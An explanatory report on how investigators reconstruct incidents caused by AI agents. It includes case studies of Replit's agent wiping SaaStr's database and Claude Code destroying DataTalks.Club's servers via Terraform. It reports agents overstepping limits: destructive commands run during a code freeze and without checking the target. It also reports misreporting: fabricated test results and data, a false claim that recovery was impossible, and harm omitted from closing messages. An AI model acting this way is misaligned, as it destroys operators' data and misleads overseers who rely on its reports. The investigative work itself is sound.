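# How investigators reconstruct incidents caused by AI agents in companies

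## The records an agent leaves and the questions investigators ask

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a request to another program, and acts on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can change the files, mailboxes, databases and payment systems that its operator (the company or person that sets it to work) has given it access to. The model itself produces only text. Software around the model reads that text, carries out the action it requests and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message. Each requested action is called a tool call. Companies use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, sort email and manage cloud servers.

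Some of these agents have deleted live databases, exposed private files or entered systems nobody meant them to enter. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) counted 63 publicly reported incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. These counts include researchers' demonstrations.

An inquiry into such an incident has to establish what happened, why the agent did it, and who is responsible. Missing rows in a database can show what happened, even without access to the model. To explain why, investigators need the model's input and often have to run experiments. Responsibility depends on facts that may not be in any log, such as who gave the agent its access, what the vendor (the company that supplies the agent or the model inside it) promised, and what the law requires. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert,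 2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, identifies the central problem as separating what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended. Investigators can usually trace a destructive command in ordinary software to a person who typed it or wrote the script, but an agent may issue one that nobody typed or scripted.

### One deletion, six records

In this invented example, Dana is an engineer at a bicycle parts wholesaler. At 14:05 she types a request for the company's coding agent to clear out the old test orders. The agent opens the project's configuration file, finds a database address, and uses the cloud access key saved on Dana's laptop to delete a table named "orders" at that address, which belongs to the live database. At 14:08 the agent reports in its closing message that the test orders are gone. At 15:30 a customer calls about a missing delivery.

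The chat shows what Dana asked for and what she read afterwards. It is her best evidence that she never asked the agent to delete live data, but it is poor evidence of what the agent did. When Wang and colleagues ran agents in rebuilt incidents, the agents omitted or denied the harm in their closing messages in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with the model Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

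The full model input is much longer than the chat. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the vendor or operator), earlier messages, the configuration file and the output of every earlier command. This record shows what information the model had when it chose to delete. Investigators will pursue different questions depending on whether the file had a comment marking the database as live or contained only an address. But the input alone can't show which part of it led to the deletion. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reports that the assembled input usually disappears with the request if nobody logs it.

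The tool call is recorded in the agent trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent received, wrote and did in one session. At 14:07:30 the model requested a deletion command for a particular address. This establishes that the command came from the model and that Dana did not type it, but not that the command worked. A trace may also contain the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Gruber and Hilgert caution against relying on this reasoning to answer the "why" question, because over 2025 vendors moved towards encrypting it and exposing only summaries, and because studies have found that models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers.

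One second later, the cloud host received the command as an API request, a structured message from one program to another. The host's audit log, which records who did what and when, lists the request under Dana's key. The entry shows that someone or something with a valid key requested the deletion and that the host accepted the request. The host keeps this log separately from the trace, so investigators can use it to check the trace.

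The evidence that the deletion took effect is the database's own log, which records that the table was dropped at 14:07:31. The log lists the account as "app_admin", which the host's software uses for every connection, so neither Dana nor the agent appears.

Finally, the backup record lists an intact copy from 02:00 that night. The copy shows what existed before the deletion and that about twelve hours of orders were permanently lost. If the same key had also allowed the agent to delete backups, the backup record would show that too.

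| Record | What it establishes | Usual holder | Name it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The request, and what the user read afterwards | Operator or agent vendor | Dana |
| Full model input | The information in front of the model when it chose | Agent vendor, or operator if it runs the software | Session number, Dana's account |
| Tool call in the trace | The exact action the model requested | Agent vendor or operator | Session number, model |
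| API request | A valid credential asked for the deletion, and the host accepted | Cloud host | Dana |
| Database log | The deletion took effect, and when | Operator or cloud host | Shared account |
| Backup record | What existed before, and what the company can restore | Cloud host | Automatic scheduler |

### When the agent holds an employee's key

Without the trace, investigators can see from the audit log that Dana's key was used from Dana's laptop during working hours. Dana would have produced the same entry by typing the command herself. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) makes the general point that when an agent acts through a person's credential (a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system), every later log is the same as if the person had acted.

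Investigators can link the host's records to the agent's trace by matching times and targets. The trace has a tool call at 14:07:30 and the host has a request with the same target a second later, so the two probably belong together. This works if the trace survives, the clocks agree, and Dana was not working on the same database at that moment. It also relies on a record that an interested party may control. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* objects to conventional logging because the party whose behaviour is in question writes, stores and displays the log.

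Better-designed credentials would save investigators from guessing whether a person or an agent made a request. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes delegated credentials that carry separate identifiers for the two. One common token format already has a field for the acting party, so the host could log the request as the agent's, made on Dana's behalf. But every later system has to preserve both identifiers, and in the invented case the database would still log "app_admin".

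*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists shared accounts as one of several ways a company can lose track of who is accountable for an agent's actions. An agent may serve many people without any record of whose task it was doing, or the company's identity system may not link the agent to an owner. The same framework holds that mature standards can already close these gaps. Many organisations don't seem to have adopted them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. In February 2026, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), was still asking for views on how to identify agents and audit what they do.

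Attribution means tying an action to the agent, the person and the organisation behind it. This is harder still when the damaged system belongs to someone else. The victim can see the harmful requests but can't tell which vendor's model produced them, or in which session. The vendor has logs tied to customer accounts, but can't efficiently find the right session among the many running at once. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes this split in the evidence and points out that human attackers create the same difficulty.

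### Kinds of cause

Even if the wholesaler has all six records and knows that the agent did it, "the model made a mistake" is too vague to be much use. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a more specific framework, adapted from how safety investigators in fields such as aviation trace an accident back through a chain of causes. It sorts causal factors into three groups.

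System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and surrounding software. For example, vendor software that never pauses for approval before a deletion is a system factor.

Contextual factors are specific to the job. They cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it encountered. In Dana's case, the request didn't name a database, her key could delete live tables although the job needed only test data, and the configuration file may have been misleading. A prompt injection (text planted in an email, file or web page that an agent treats as an instruction) is also a contextual factor.

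Cognitive errors are the closest to the harm. The framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. If the agent never opened the part of the file that identified the live database, that would be an observation error. If the label was in its input but it still treated the data as test data, that would be an error of understanding. Choosing a needlessly destructive method would be a decision-making error, and mistyping the target would be an execution error. Ezell and colleagues stress that these labels describe observable flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mental state.

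The groups overlap, and one incident can have causes in all of them. They generate hypotheses, and the second half of the framework lists the information needed to test them:

- activity logs, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of each surrounding component, with timestamps and identifiers
- system documentation and access, including the exact model version, settings such as the random seed, change logs, and in serious cases access to the model itself
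- tool information, including what each tool allowed, how the agent got access, what errors occurred, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction

For the deletion, that last item corresponds to the database log and the backup record. Within the activity logs, user prompts and outside information help investigators identify contextual factors, and the system prompt helps them identify system factors. To identify cognitive errors, they rely on the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the log metadata. Encrypted or summarised reasoning therefore makes it harder to determine what the agent got wrong.

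Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and having developers and deployers keep fuller logs for investigators who request them. But those logs may be deleted before investigators ask. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected policy violation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. A company that discovers a deletion only when it prepares its quarterly accounts may find that the vendor has no copy of the session.

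### Full, partial and outside-only access

Even where every record exists, no single party is likely to hold them all. Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model of AI forensics around this problem and distinguish three levels of access. Full ("white-box") access covers the model's internal parameters, its training data and the process that produced it. Partial ("grey-box") access covers the deployment's prompts, logs, tool calls, stored documents and configuration, but not the model's internals. Outside-only ("black-box") access covers inputs, outputs and timing, and the investigator depends on the other parties' cooperation for anything more.

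They illustrate the levels with an invented financial adviser's assistant that steers clients to a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, which has full access, links the steering to poisoned training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant can show that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. From outside, the regulator can demonstrate a harmful pattern using a substitute model but can't separate a fault in the model from a fault in its inputs. It then learns that the provider has updated the model. They consider the missing safeguard to be a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, configuration and surroundings produced a given behaviour.

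Investigators with access to the model, however, may still lack records of the incident. The vendor of Dana's agent might have every parameter but not the database log, so it could study the model's tendency to delete but couldn't confirm that a table disappeared. Dehghantanha and Homayoun concede that access in practice is often fragmentary, and they call their workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

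Their more immediately practical advice is to collect the most perishable evidence within reach first. Data in the processor's memory can vanish within a request, and live network traffic lasts only while in transit. Logs and document stores last longer, and training data is the most stable. For the wholesaler, following this advice means copying the session before anyone asks the agent to repair the damage. Often the provider holds the durable evidence that might best explain the cause, and the party first harmed cannot get it. Whether a log exists may matter more than who can access it, which is one reason the EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems.

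### Why running the model again doesn't settle the question

The wholesaler cannot determine what happened at 14:07 by giving the agent Dana's request again, whether the agent then deletes the live table, deletes the test table, or stops to ask.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a model given one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued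 with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds. Other users' requests can therefore shift the probabilities slightly, which is enough to change the model's choice when two tokens are nearly tied. When the calculations were redesigned so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers were identical. This fix slows the computation, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) warns that repeatability is lost when the graphics processor or software version changes.

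Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw sometimes handled the same reminder request by creating a scheduled job and sometimes by editing a notes file. They attribute such differences to random sampling, small changes in the input the software assembles, and outside services that respond differently each time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured the effect by running six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to those tools scored 0.69. The closing messages matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Vague requests like Dana's produced less consistent details, scoring 0.52. Yagubyan found no significant link between varying details and task failure, but the study used simulated tools such as calendars and contact lists, where a differently worded search does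 no damage. In a deletion, the details determine what gets deleted, so a variation could do more harm.

Investigators can still learn from the model by asking a narrower question. In a replay, they restore a recorded session up to the decision, hold every earlier step fixed, and run the model from that point many times, often with one detail changed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) sets this out formally. Let $c_t$ be the model's input at step $t$, and $\tilde{c}_t$ the same input with a single edit. The investigator draws $N$ actions from the model $M$ under each:

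$$a_t^{(r)} \sim M(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad \tilde{a}_t^{(r)} \sim M(\cdot \mid \tilde{c}_t), \qquad r = 1, \dots, N$$

and compares them. Suppose the original input leads to deletion of the live table in 13 of 20 draws, and the same input with the address labelled "live" leads to it in 1 of 20. Then the missing label probably mattered. Suppose instead that the unedited input leads to deletion in only 2 of 20. The agent still deleted the table that afternoon, and the replay shows only that the deletion was an unlikely draw.

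All this assumes that the replay restores the original conditions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones, instead of claiming that they reproduce. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), which compares replay methods, finds that *Causal Agent Replay* does not report its own match rate and that another method, REFLECT, reports no measure of fidelity. A sensible minimum is to replay the session with nothing changed and discount any effect smaller than the variation that appears.

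Outsiders rarely have a session to restore, but they can attempt a replication, which rebuilds the incident in an artificial setting from published reports. Wang and colleagues pair each rebuilt incident with a control that lacks only the reported cause. They have a current model make the decision again, because rerunning the recorded commands would test only the commands. If harm occurs in the rebuilt incident but not in the control, the result supports the report's explanation, though only as evidence about similar situations, usually with a different model from the one involved. A replication that produces no harm doesn't refute the report, since published accounts seldom include the conversation and tool outputs that came just before the harmful step.

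## Replit's agent deletes the SaaStr database, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes the code, runs it and puts the app online. Jason Lemkin is an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he used Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. On the night of 17 July he found the database empty. The agent told him it had deleted everything and that he could not get the data back.

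The second statement was false. The first is probably true, but nearly all the public evidence for it comes from a chat record that Lemkin kept and posted in pieces. Much of what he posted consists of the agent's answers to angry questions.

### Timeline

Lemkin wrote about the project on X almost every day, so most of the events have a date.

- 10 July: Lemkin started the app, according to Rebholz (2025), in *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, who went through the posts day by day.
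- 13 July: The agent added invented people to the database while trying to fix bugs, and overwrote the app's database without asking.
- 16 July: The agent admitted that it had made up test results, and called itself "lazy and deceptive".
- 17 July: Lemkin complained of a whole day of fake data, fake reports and false claims about a unit test (an automated check of one small piece of code). The date comes from TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.
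- Night of 17 to 18 July: Lemkin found the database empty during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code. He questioned the agent and posted screenshots.
- 18 July: Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, contacted him in the morning.
- 19 July: Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all.
- 20 July: Masad replied in public. Lemkin wrote that the agent had just broken another freeze, seconds after he posted that freezes were impossible to enforce.
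- 21 July: Replit launched separate development and production databases in a beta version.

The freeze consisted only of written instructions. The project file replit.md, which held Lemkin's directives to the agent, included the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and he repeated the order in chat, but nothing in the platform stopped the agent from running a command.

The agent invented people on 13 July and produced false reports on 16 and 17 July, before the deletion, but several press accounts described these fabrications as an attempt to cover it up. SFist, a San Francisco news site, wrote that the agent tried to hide the incident by fabricating reports and user data. Lemkin separately accused the agent of concealing the deletion. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes posts in which he wrote that the agent "hid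 and lied about it", that it had again claimed its unit tests passed, and that he caught it when a batch job failed. This may be a real case of misreporting after the fact, but the quoted posts don't show whether the agent made the test claims before or after the data disappeared.

Other details also differ between accounts. Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's staff, then complained that it was full of half-truths. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* dates the letter to the day before the deletion, though some readers took it as an apology for the deletion. Lemkin also said he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS". In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025), that remark follows his description of a 4,000-record database of fictional people. SaaStr's own later account,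 *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, says the eleven warnings were about the code freeze.

The agent's false claim about recovery still appeared in press coverage after Lemkin corrected it. On 23 July, four days after he reported that the rollback had worked, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) stated that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

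### Where each claim comes from

Nobody has published a complete transcript. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin never posted his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The public record consists of his commentary, screenshots of selected messages, and a few statements by Masad. These sources support some of the main claims better than others.

| Claim | Origin | Other public evidence |
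|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Agent's own words, in screenshots | Masad confirmed it on 20 July |
| The command was `npm run db:push` | Agent's own words, in screenshots | None |
| The agent "panicked" | Agent's own words, in screenshots | None |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | Agent's own words, in screenshots | SaaStr repeats the figures |
| The agent acted during a freeze | Lemkin's posts and the agent's own words | Masad acknowledged complaints about freezes |
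| The agent destroyed "months of work" | Agent's own words, in screenshots | Contradicted: the project was eight days old |
| Rollback was impossible | Agent's own words, in screenshots | Contradicted by Lemkin, Masad and Replit's documentation |

Only the first row was confirmed by someone who could have checked the platform's records. Masad wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". He didn't specify the command, the time or the number of records deleted.

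The record counts are somewhat doubtful because they came from an agent that had been inventing people since 13 July. No count from the database itself is public, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 1,206 executives were real. SaaStr presumably knew its own contacts and did not dispute the figure. The agent's phrase "months of work" is easier to check. Lemkin had begun on 10 July, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he put his loss at around 100 hours of work on what he called a demo app, although it held real data. The agent may have been counting the time spent gathering the contacts, or it may equally have produced a phrase that suits an apology.

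Accounts differ on who recovered the data. *Fortune* reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. *Fast Company*'s interview with Masad, quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin triggered the restore and Replit's backups supplied the data.

The records that could settle these points have never become public:

- the database's own log, with the time and text of the command that removed the data
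- the full model input at the step before that command, including Replit's system prompt
- the complete list of tool calls and their outputs, including the query that made the database look empty
- the saved state that Lemkin restored, and when Replit had captured it
- the exact model. heise online reports that Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, while The Stack describes a combination of the two.

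Replit was unusually well placed to produce most of this evidence. It supplied the agent, ran the platform and hosted the database, so the evidence was not spread across companies with different interests. Masad's post, as Athrappully quotes it, also promised that Replit would "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened".

Replit does not appear to have published a reconstruction of the incident. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) describes all seven posts on the company's blog that month. One announces the separate databases, and another, from 29 July, presents safety features and mentions Lemkin's case as the kind of problem they should prevent. Neither post reconstructs what happened. A later document could exist, but none has surfaced publicly. The *Fast Company* interview is the nearest substitute, but readers cannot check its answers against a log.

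### The command does not explain the loss

The agent's account of the deletion is specific, which is part of why people believed it. The longest published quotation is in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. In it, the agent wrote that it ran `npm run db:push` because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty, and that it had thought the command would be safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

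Drizzle is a code library that keeps a description of the database's tables inside the project. `npm run` starts a script by name, and in a Drizzle project a script named `db:push` normally changes the database to match that description. If a table or column in the database is missing from the description, a push can delete it along with its contents. Prisma, which makes a competing tool, traces most data loss caused by agents to a few commands that change a database's structure.

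`db:push` is a plausible cause in general, but the order of events counts against it here. By the agent's own account, the database already looked empty before it ran the command, and "No changes detected" should mean that Drizzle had found nothing to alter. This also fits what the agent first told Lemkin that night, which was that the system had worked at his last login and "something happened between then and now that cleared the data".

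The screenshots are compatible with at least three sequences of events. The agent may have emptied the database with an earlier command, in which case the push did little or nothing. The data may still have been there when a query failed or went to the wrong place, and the push then destroyed intact tables. Or the push may have come first, and the agent later described the steps in the wrong order. Masad's statement is consistent with all three, because in each the agent did the damage.

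Which sequence occurred matters for prevention. In the first, nobody has identified the step that destroyed the data. In the second, the agent misread the state of the database and made things worse trying to repair it, so a check on the failed query might have saved the data. With a database log showing when the tables lost their contents, an investigator could probably tell the two apart in minutes by comparing that time with the time of the push. Researchers have since rebuilt the incident offline, but that cannot show which sequence occurred on Lemkin's project.

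Lemkin later came to doubt the agent's account. He told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent when it reported deleting the database, and that challenging it would have shown "it was wrong". He may have meant only the agent's claim that the data could not be recovered.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Lemkin's wording also affects how much weight the agent's answers deserve. Tom's Hardware quotes one of his questions: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed and listed its failings. The question had already stated the act, its extent, the lack of permission and the freeze, so the agent's agreement on those points adds very little. When he asked it to rate the severity of what it had done, it gave 95 out of 100. If he had asked whether a platform fault could have emptied the database, the agent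 might well have made a fluent case for that.

A language model answers a question about its own conduct as it answers any other, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation. If its earlier commands and their outputs are still in its input, it can copy them accurately. The input doesn't include its motive unless the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. People who break something at work often write that they panicked, and models learn from such writing. The agent's statement of which command it ran is therefore better evidence than its claim that it panicked, because it could have copied the command from its session, and anyone with the session could check it.

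The claim that rollback was impossible concerned Replit's platform, not the agent's conduct. Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which left it to guess. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model's guesses about its own capabilities can also change when the question is asked again.

Researchers have measured how reliable models' accounts of themselves are, with mostly discouraging results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the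 tens, but the researchers found no sign of that method in the computation.

Even the reasoning a model writes before it answers can omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An investigator who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

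Models have some access to their own earlier processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings. In a second experiment, closer to Lemkin's situation, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended, and could give a reason, when Lindsey had also planted the matching concept in its earlier internal state. A model can therefore draw on its actual past state and still give a false account of its intentions.

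The most favourable evidence for self-reports comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices, for example between flats or loans, according to randomly assigned preferences. The models could then report with fair accuracy how much weight they gave to each feature, and further training improved the reports. Self-reports therefore have some value, but a preference that holds across hundreds of choices is easier to report than the cause of a single command. The researchers could also check the answers because they had set the preferences themselves.

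Agents give unreliable answers even to the simpler question of what they did. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents often left the harm out of their closing messages. Lemkin's agent, when questioned, accepted every accusation and wrongly described the loss as permanent. Whether an agent understates or overstates the harm seems to depend partly on the kind of answer the conversation prompts.

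Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea, even for a user who wants working code. When an investigator questions an agent, each accusation also becomes part of the input for the next answer, which is another reason to copy the session first. The answers are then best treated as leads to check against the logs. An agent in the coding tool Cursor produced a similar confession in April 2026, and many readers again took it as a finding.

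### How Replit, Lemkin and the critics divided the blame

Masad accepted responsibility before anyone had to prove it. In a post on 20 July, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered a refund but did not give an amount. Lemkin had earlier reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days, and more than $200 on a single later day.

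This concession let Lemkin get his money back without a database log, but it also removed much of the pressure to publish one. Outsiders learned that Replit's agent was at fault and which safeguards Replit thought were missing, but not which action had caused the loss.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, assigns roles similarly. Its entry, *SaaStr*, lists Replit as both developer and deployer, and Lemkin and SaaStr among those harmed. Lemkin also operated the agent, but the catalogue has no obvious category for a customer who is both operator and victim.

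Critics gave Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, a larger share of the blame. The Stack questioned whether a quickly built personal project counted as "production", and quoted Replit's quick-start documentation, which already described rollback as covering "any database changes". flyingpenguin's *Failure to RTFM Leads to Viral Integrity Vibe Breach by Replit* took up the charge that he had not read the manual. Several of Hackaday's readers thought that anyone without his own backups deserved what happened.

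Reading the manual would have spared Lemkin a day of believing the data was gone, but it would not have prevented the deletion. Professional developers keep test data and live data in separate databases to prevent such losses. Replit used a single database for both at the time, which SaaStr says it never imagined. Replit also promoted the product with the story of a manager with "0 coding skills" who had built software on it. It is hard to fault users for not taking a precaution that the tool didn't offer, when it was marketed to people who don't know the standard ones.

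As its main remedy, Replit gave new apps separate databases from 21 July and said it would move existing apps over automatically. It also gave the agent access to the internal documentation and began work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

The separation does not fully protect the production database. According to Replit's July 2026 documentation, the agent edits the development database, and when the user publishes the app, changes to that database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, carry over to production. An agent can no longer empty the live database during a working session in the way Masad described, but a table it drops in development can still disappear from production when the user publishes the app.

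## Claude Code and Terraform remove the DataTalks.Club servers, 2026

Seven months after the SaaStr deletion, another coding agent deleted a live database, and this time the owner published enough to show how it happened. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, a community whose free courses in data and machine learning have drawn more than 100,000 people. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). By about 11 pm, the agent had deleted the servers, network and database behind the course platform. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline, quotes the agent and reports what AWS found.

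### Terraform and its state file

Terraform is a tool for managing cloud infrastructure. The user describes in text files the servers, networks and databases that should exist, and Terraform creates, changes or deletes real ones to match. `terraform plan` lists the changes Terraform would make, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything Terraform manages in the project.

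Terraform finds the real servers through a list called the state file. According to *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp, the tool can't work without this file because the text files may describe "a database", but only the state file links that description to a particular database at AWS. HashiCorp's *State* says that the file is stored on the user's computer by default, though the company recommends keeping it in its online service. Grigorev had just switched to a new laptop, and his state file was on his old computer, though he assumed it was online.

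### From a missing state file to the wrong one

Grigorev wanted the new site to share the course platform's private network, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate. He overruled it, so a single Terraform project managed both.

Around 10 pm the agent ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state file, Terraform had no record of the course platform and began to build a second copy. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some of them. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said the list had about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. He also said he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so it was applying the plan while he was still taking in the number.

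Grigorev then told the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to identify which resources were new, so that it would delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the new one, which Grigorev didn't notice.

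The agent then decided to destroy the duplicates through Terraform instead of deleting them with the AWS tool, reasoning that this "would be cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run `terraform destroy`. The reasoning would have been sound if the state file had been the one he believed was in place.

| Point in the evening | State file in the working folder | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
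|---|---|---|
| Before the first apply | None | Nothing |
| After the stopped apply | New file, listing the duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | Old file, listing the course platform | The live platform |

Some accounts misidentify the cause. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but a destroy command at that point would not have deleted the platform. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* correctly mentions the restored file but calls it "outdated". The file led to the deletion because it was still accurate and listed the live database. Wang and colleagues label the case "wrong target", one of the most common causes of real-world harm in their catalogue.

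Two confirmation steps could have stopped the deletion, but neither did. Claude Code would normally have asked before running the command, but Grigorev saw the command anyway and agreed with it. Terraform's own prompt would have helped more, because it lists every resource to be deleted before asking for confirmation. Grigorev's timeline describes the command as "auto-approve", an option that skips this prompt. If a person had read a list that included the course database, the deletion would have been hard to mistake for a clean-up. One commenter in the Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) pointed out that agents can answer such prompts themselves.

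### The backup only AWS could see

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course on the platform. Grigorev was not worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot (a saved copy of the database) at 2 am every night. But the list of snapshots in his AWS console was empty. The console's event log had an entry for a backup made that morning, but nothing opened when he clicked on it, so he could not tell whether the backup still existed.

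The agent reached a more pessimistic conclusion. A reader of a second Hacker News thread, mirrored on frontpage, quoted its message: "No snapshots found. The database is completely lost." Claude had apparently looked for backups, whereas Replit's agent had only guessed that the data was permanently lost. Claude's findings matched what Grigorev saw in the console, but both were looking at the customer's view, which was incomplete.

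Around midnight Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS confirmed that the deletion request had covered the database and all its snapshots, but it found a snapshot on its own side that Grigorev could not see. After a call of 40 to 60 minutes, the engineer passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in Grigorev's console about a day after the deletion, and he used it to rebuild the database, including a table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

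AWS's public documentation only partly explains this. AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced an option to keep automated backups when deleting a database, but the deletion request that night evidently didn't use it. AWS warns on one page that without this option the automated backups "can't be recovered". On another, it tells customers who deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days". Both pages can be correct if AWS keeps a copy for a few days that only its staff can restore, and doesn't promise to restore it.

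A commenter in dsr12's thread who had worked at AWS for years doubted this. In his experience, AWS almost never recovered deleted data, by choice, because customers rely on it being gone. He suggested that support had only found the final snapshot that AWS takes by default when a customer deletes a database. That seems less likely, because a final snapshot should have appeared in Grigorev's own list, and AWS told him that the request was to delete everything.

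The time of the newest homework submission in the restored data could help decide between the two explanations. A nightly snapshot would contain data up to 2 am, and a final one up to about 11 pm. That time would also show whether students lost a day's work. Grigorev reported the row count and wrote that the database was fully restored, but he didn't say when the newest submission was made.

An empty backup list means that the customer can't reach any backups, but the provider may still hold some. With a time limit of perhaps six days, investigators have to ask the provider early, before they work out why the agent did what it did.

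### What the records prove and what rests on memory

Grigorev had more evidence than the customer in the SaaStr case, who had little more than a chat because Replit held the logs. He ran the agent on his own laptop and owned the AWS account, so he had the session, the commands, the Terraform folder and most of the cloud records. AWS supplied the rest by telling him what the deletion request contained. He also had no employer or vendor to consult before publishing.

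The agent worked with Grigorev's permissions, as a commenter on frontpage noted, so only the session record shows that the agent issued the command rather than Grigorev. The command `terraform destroy` doesn't list what it would delete, so an investigator also needs the state file.

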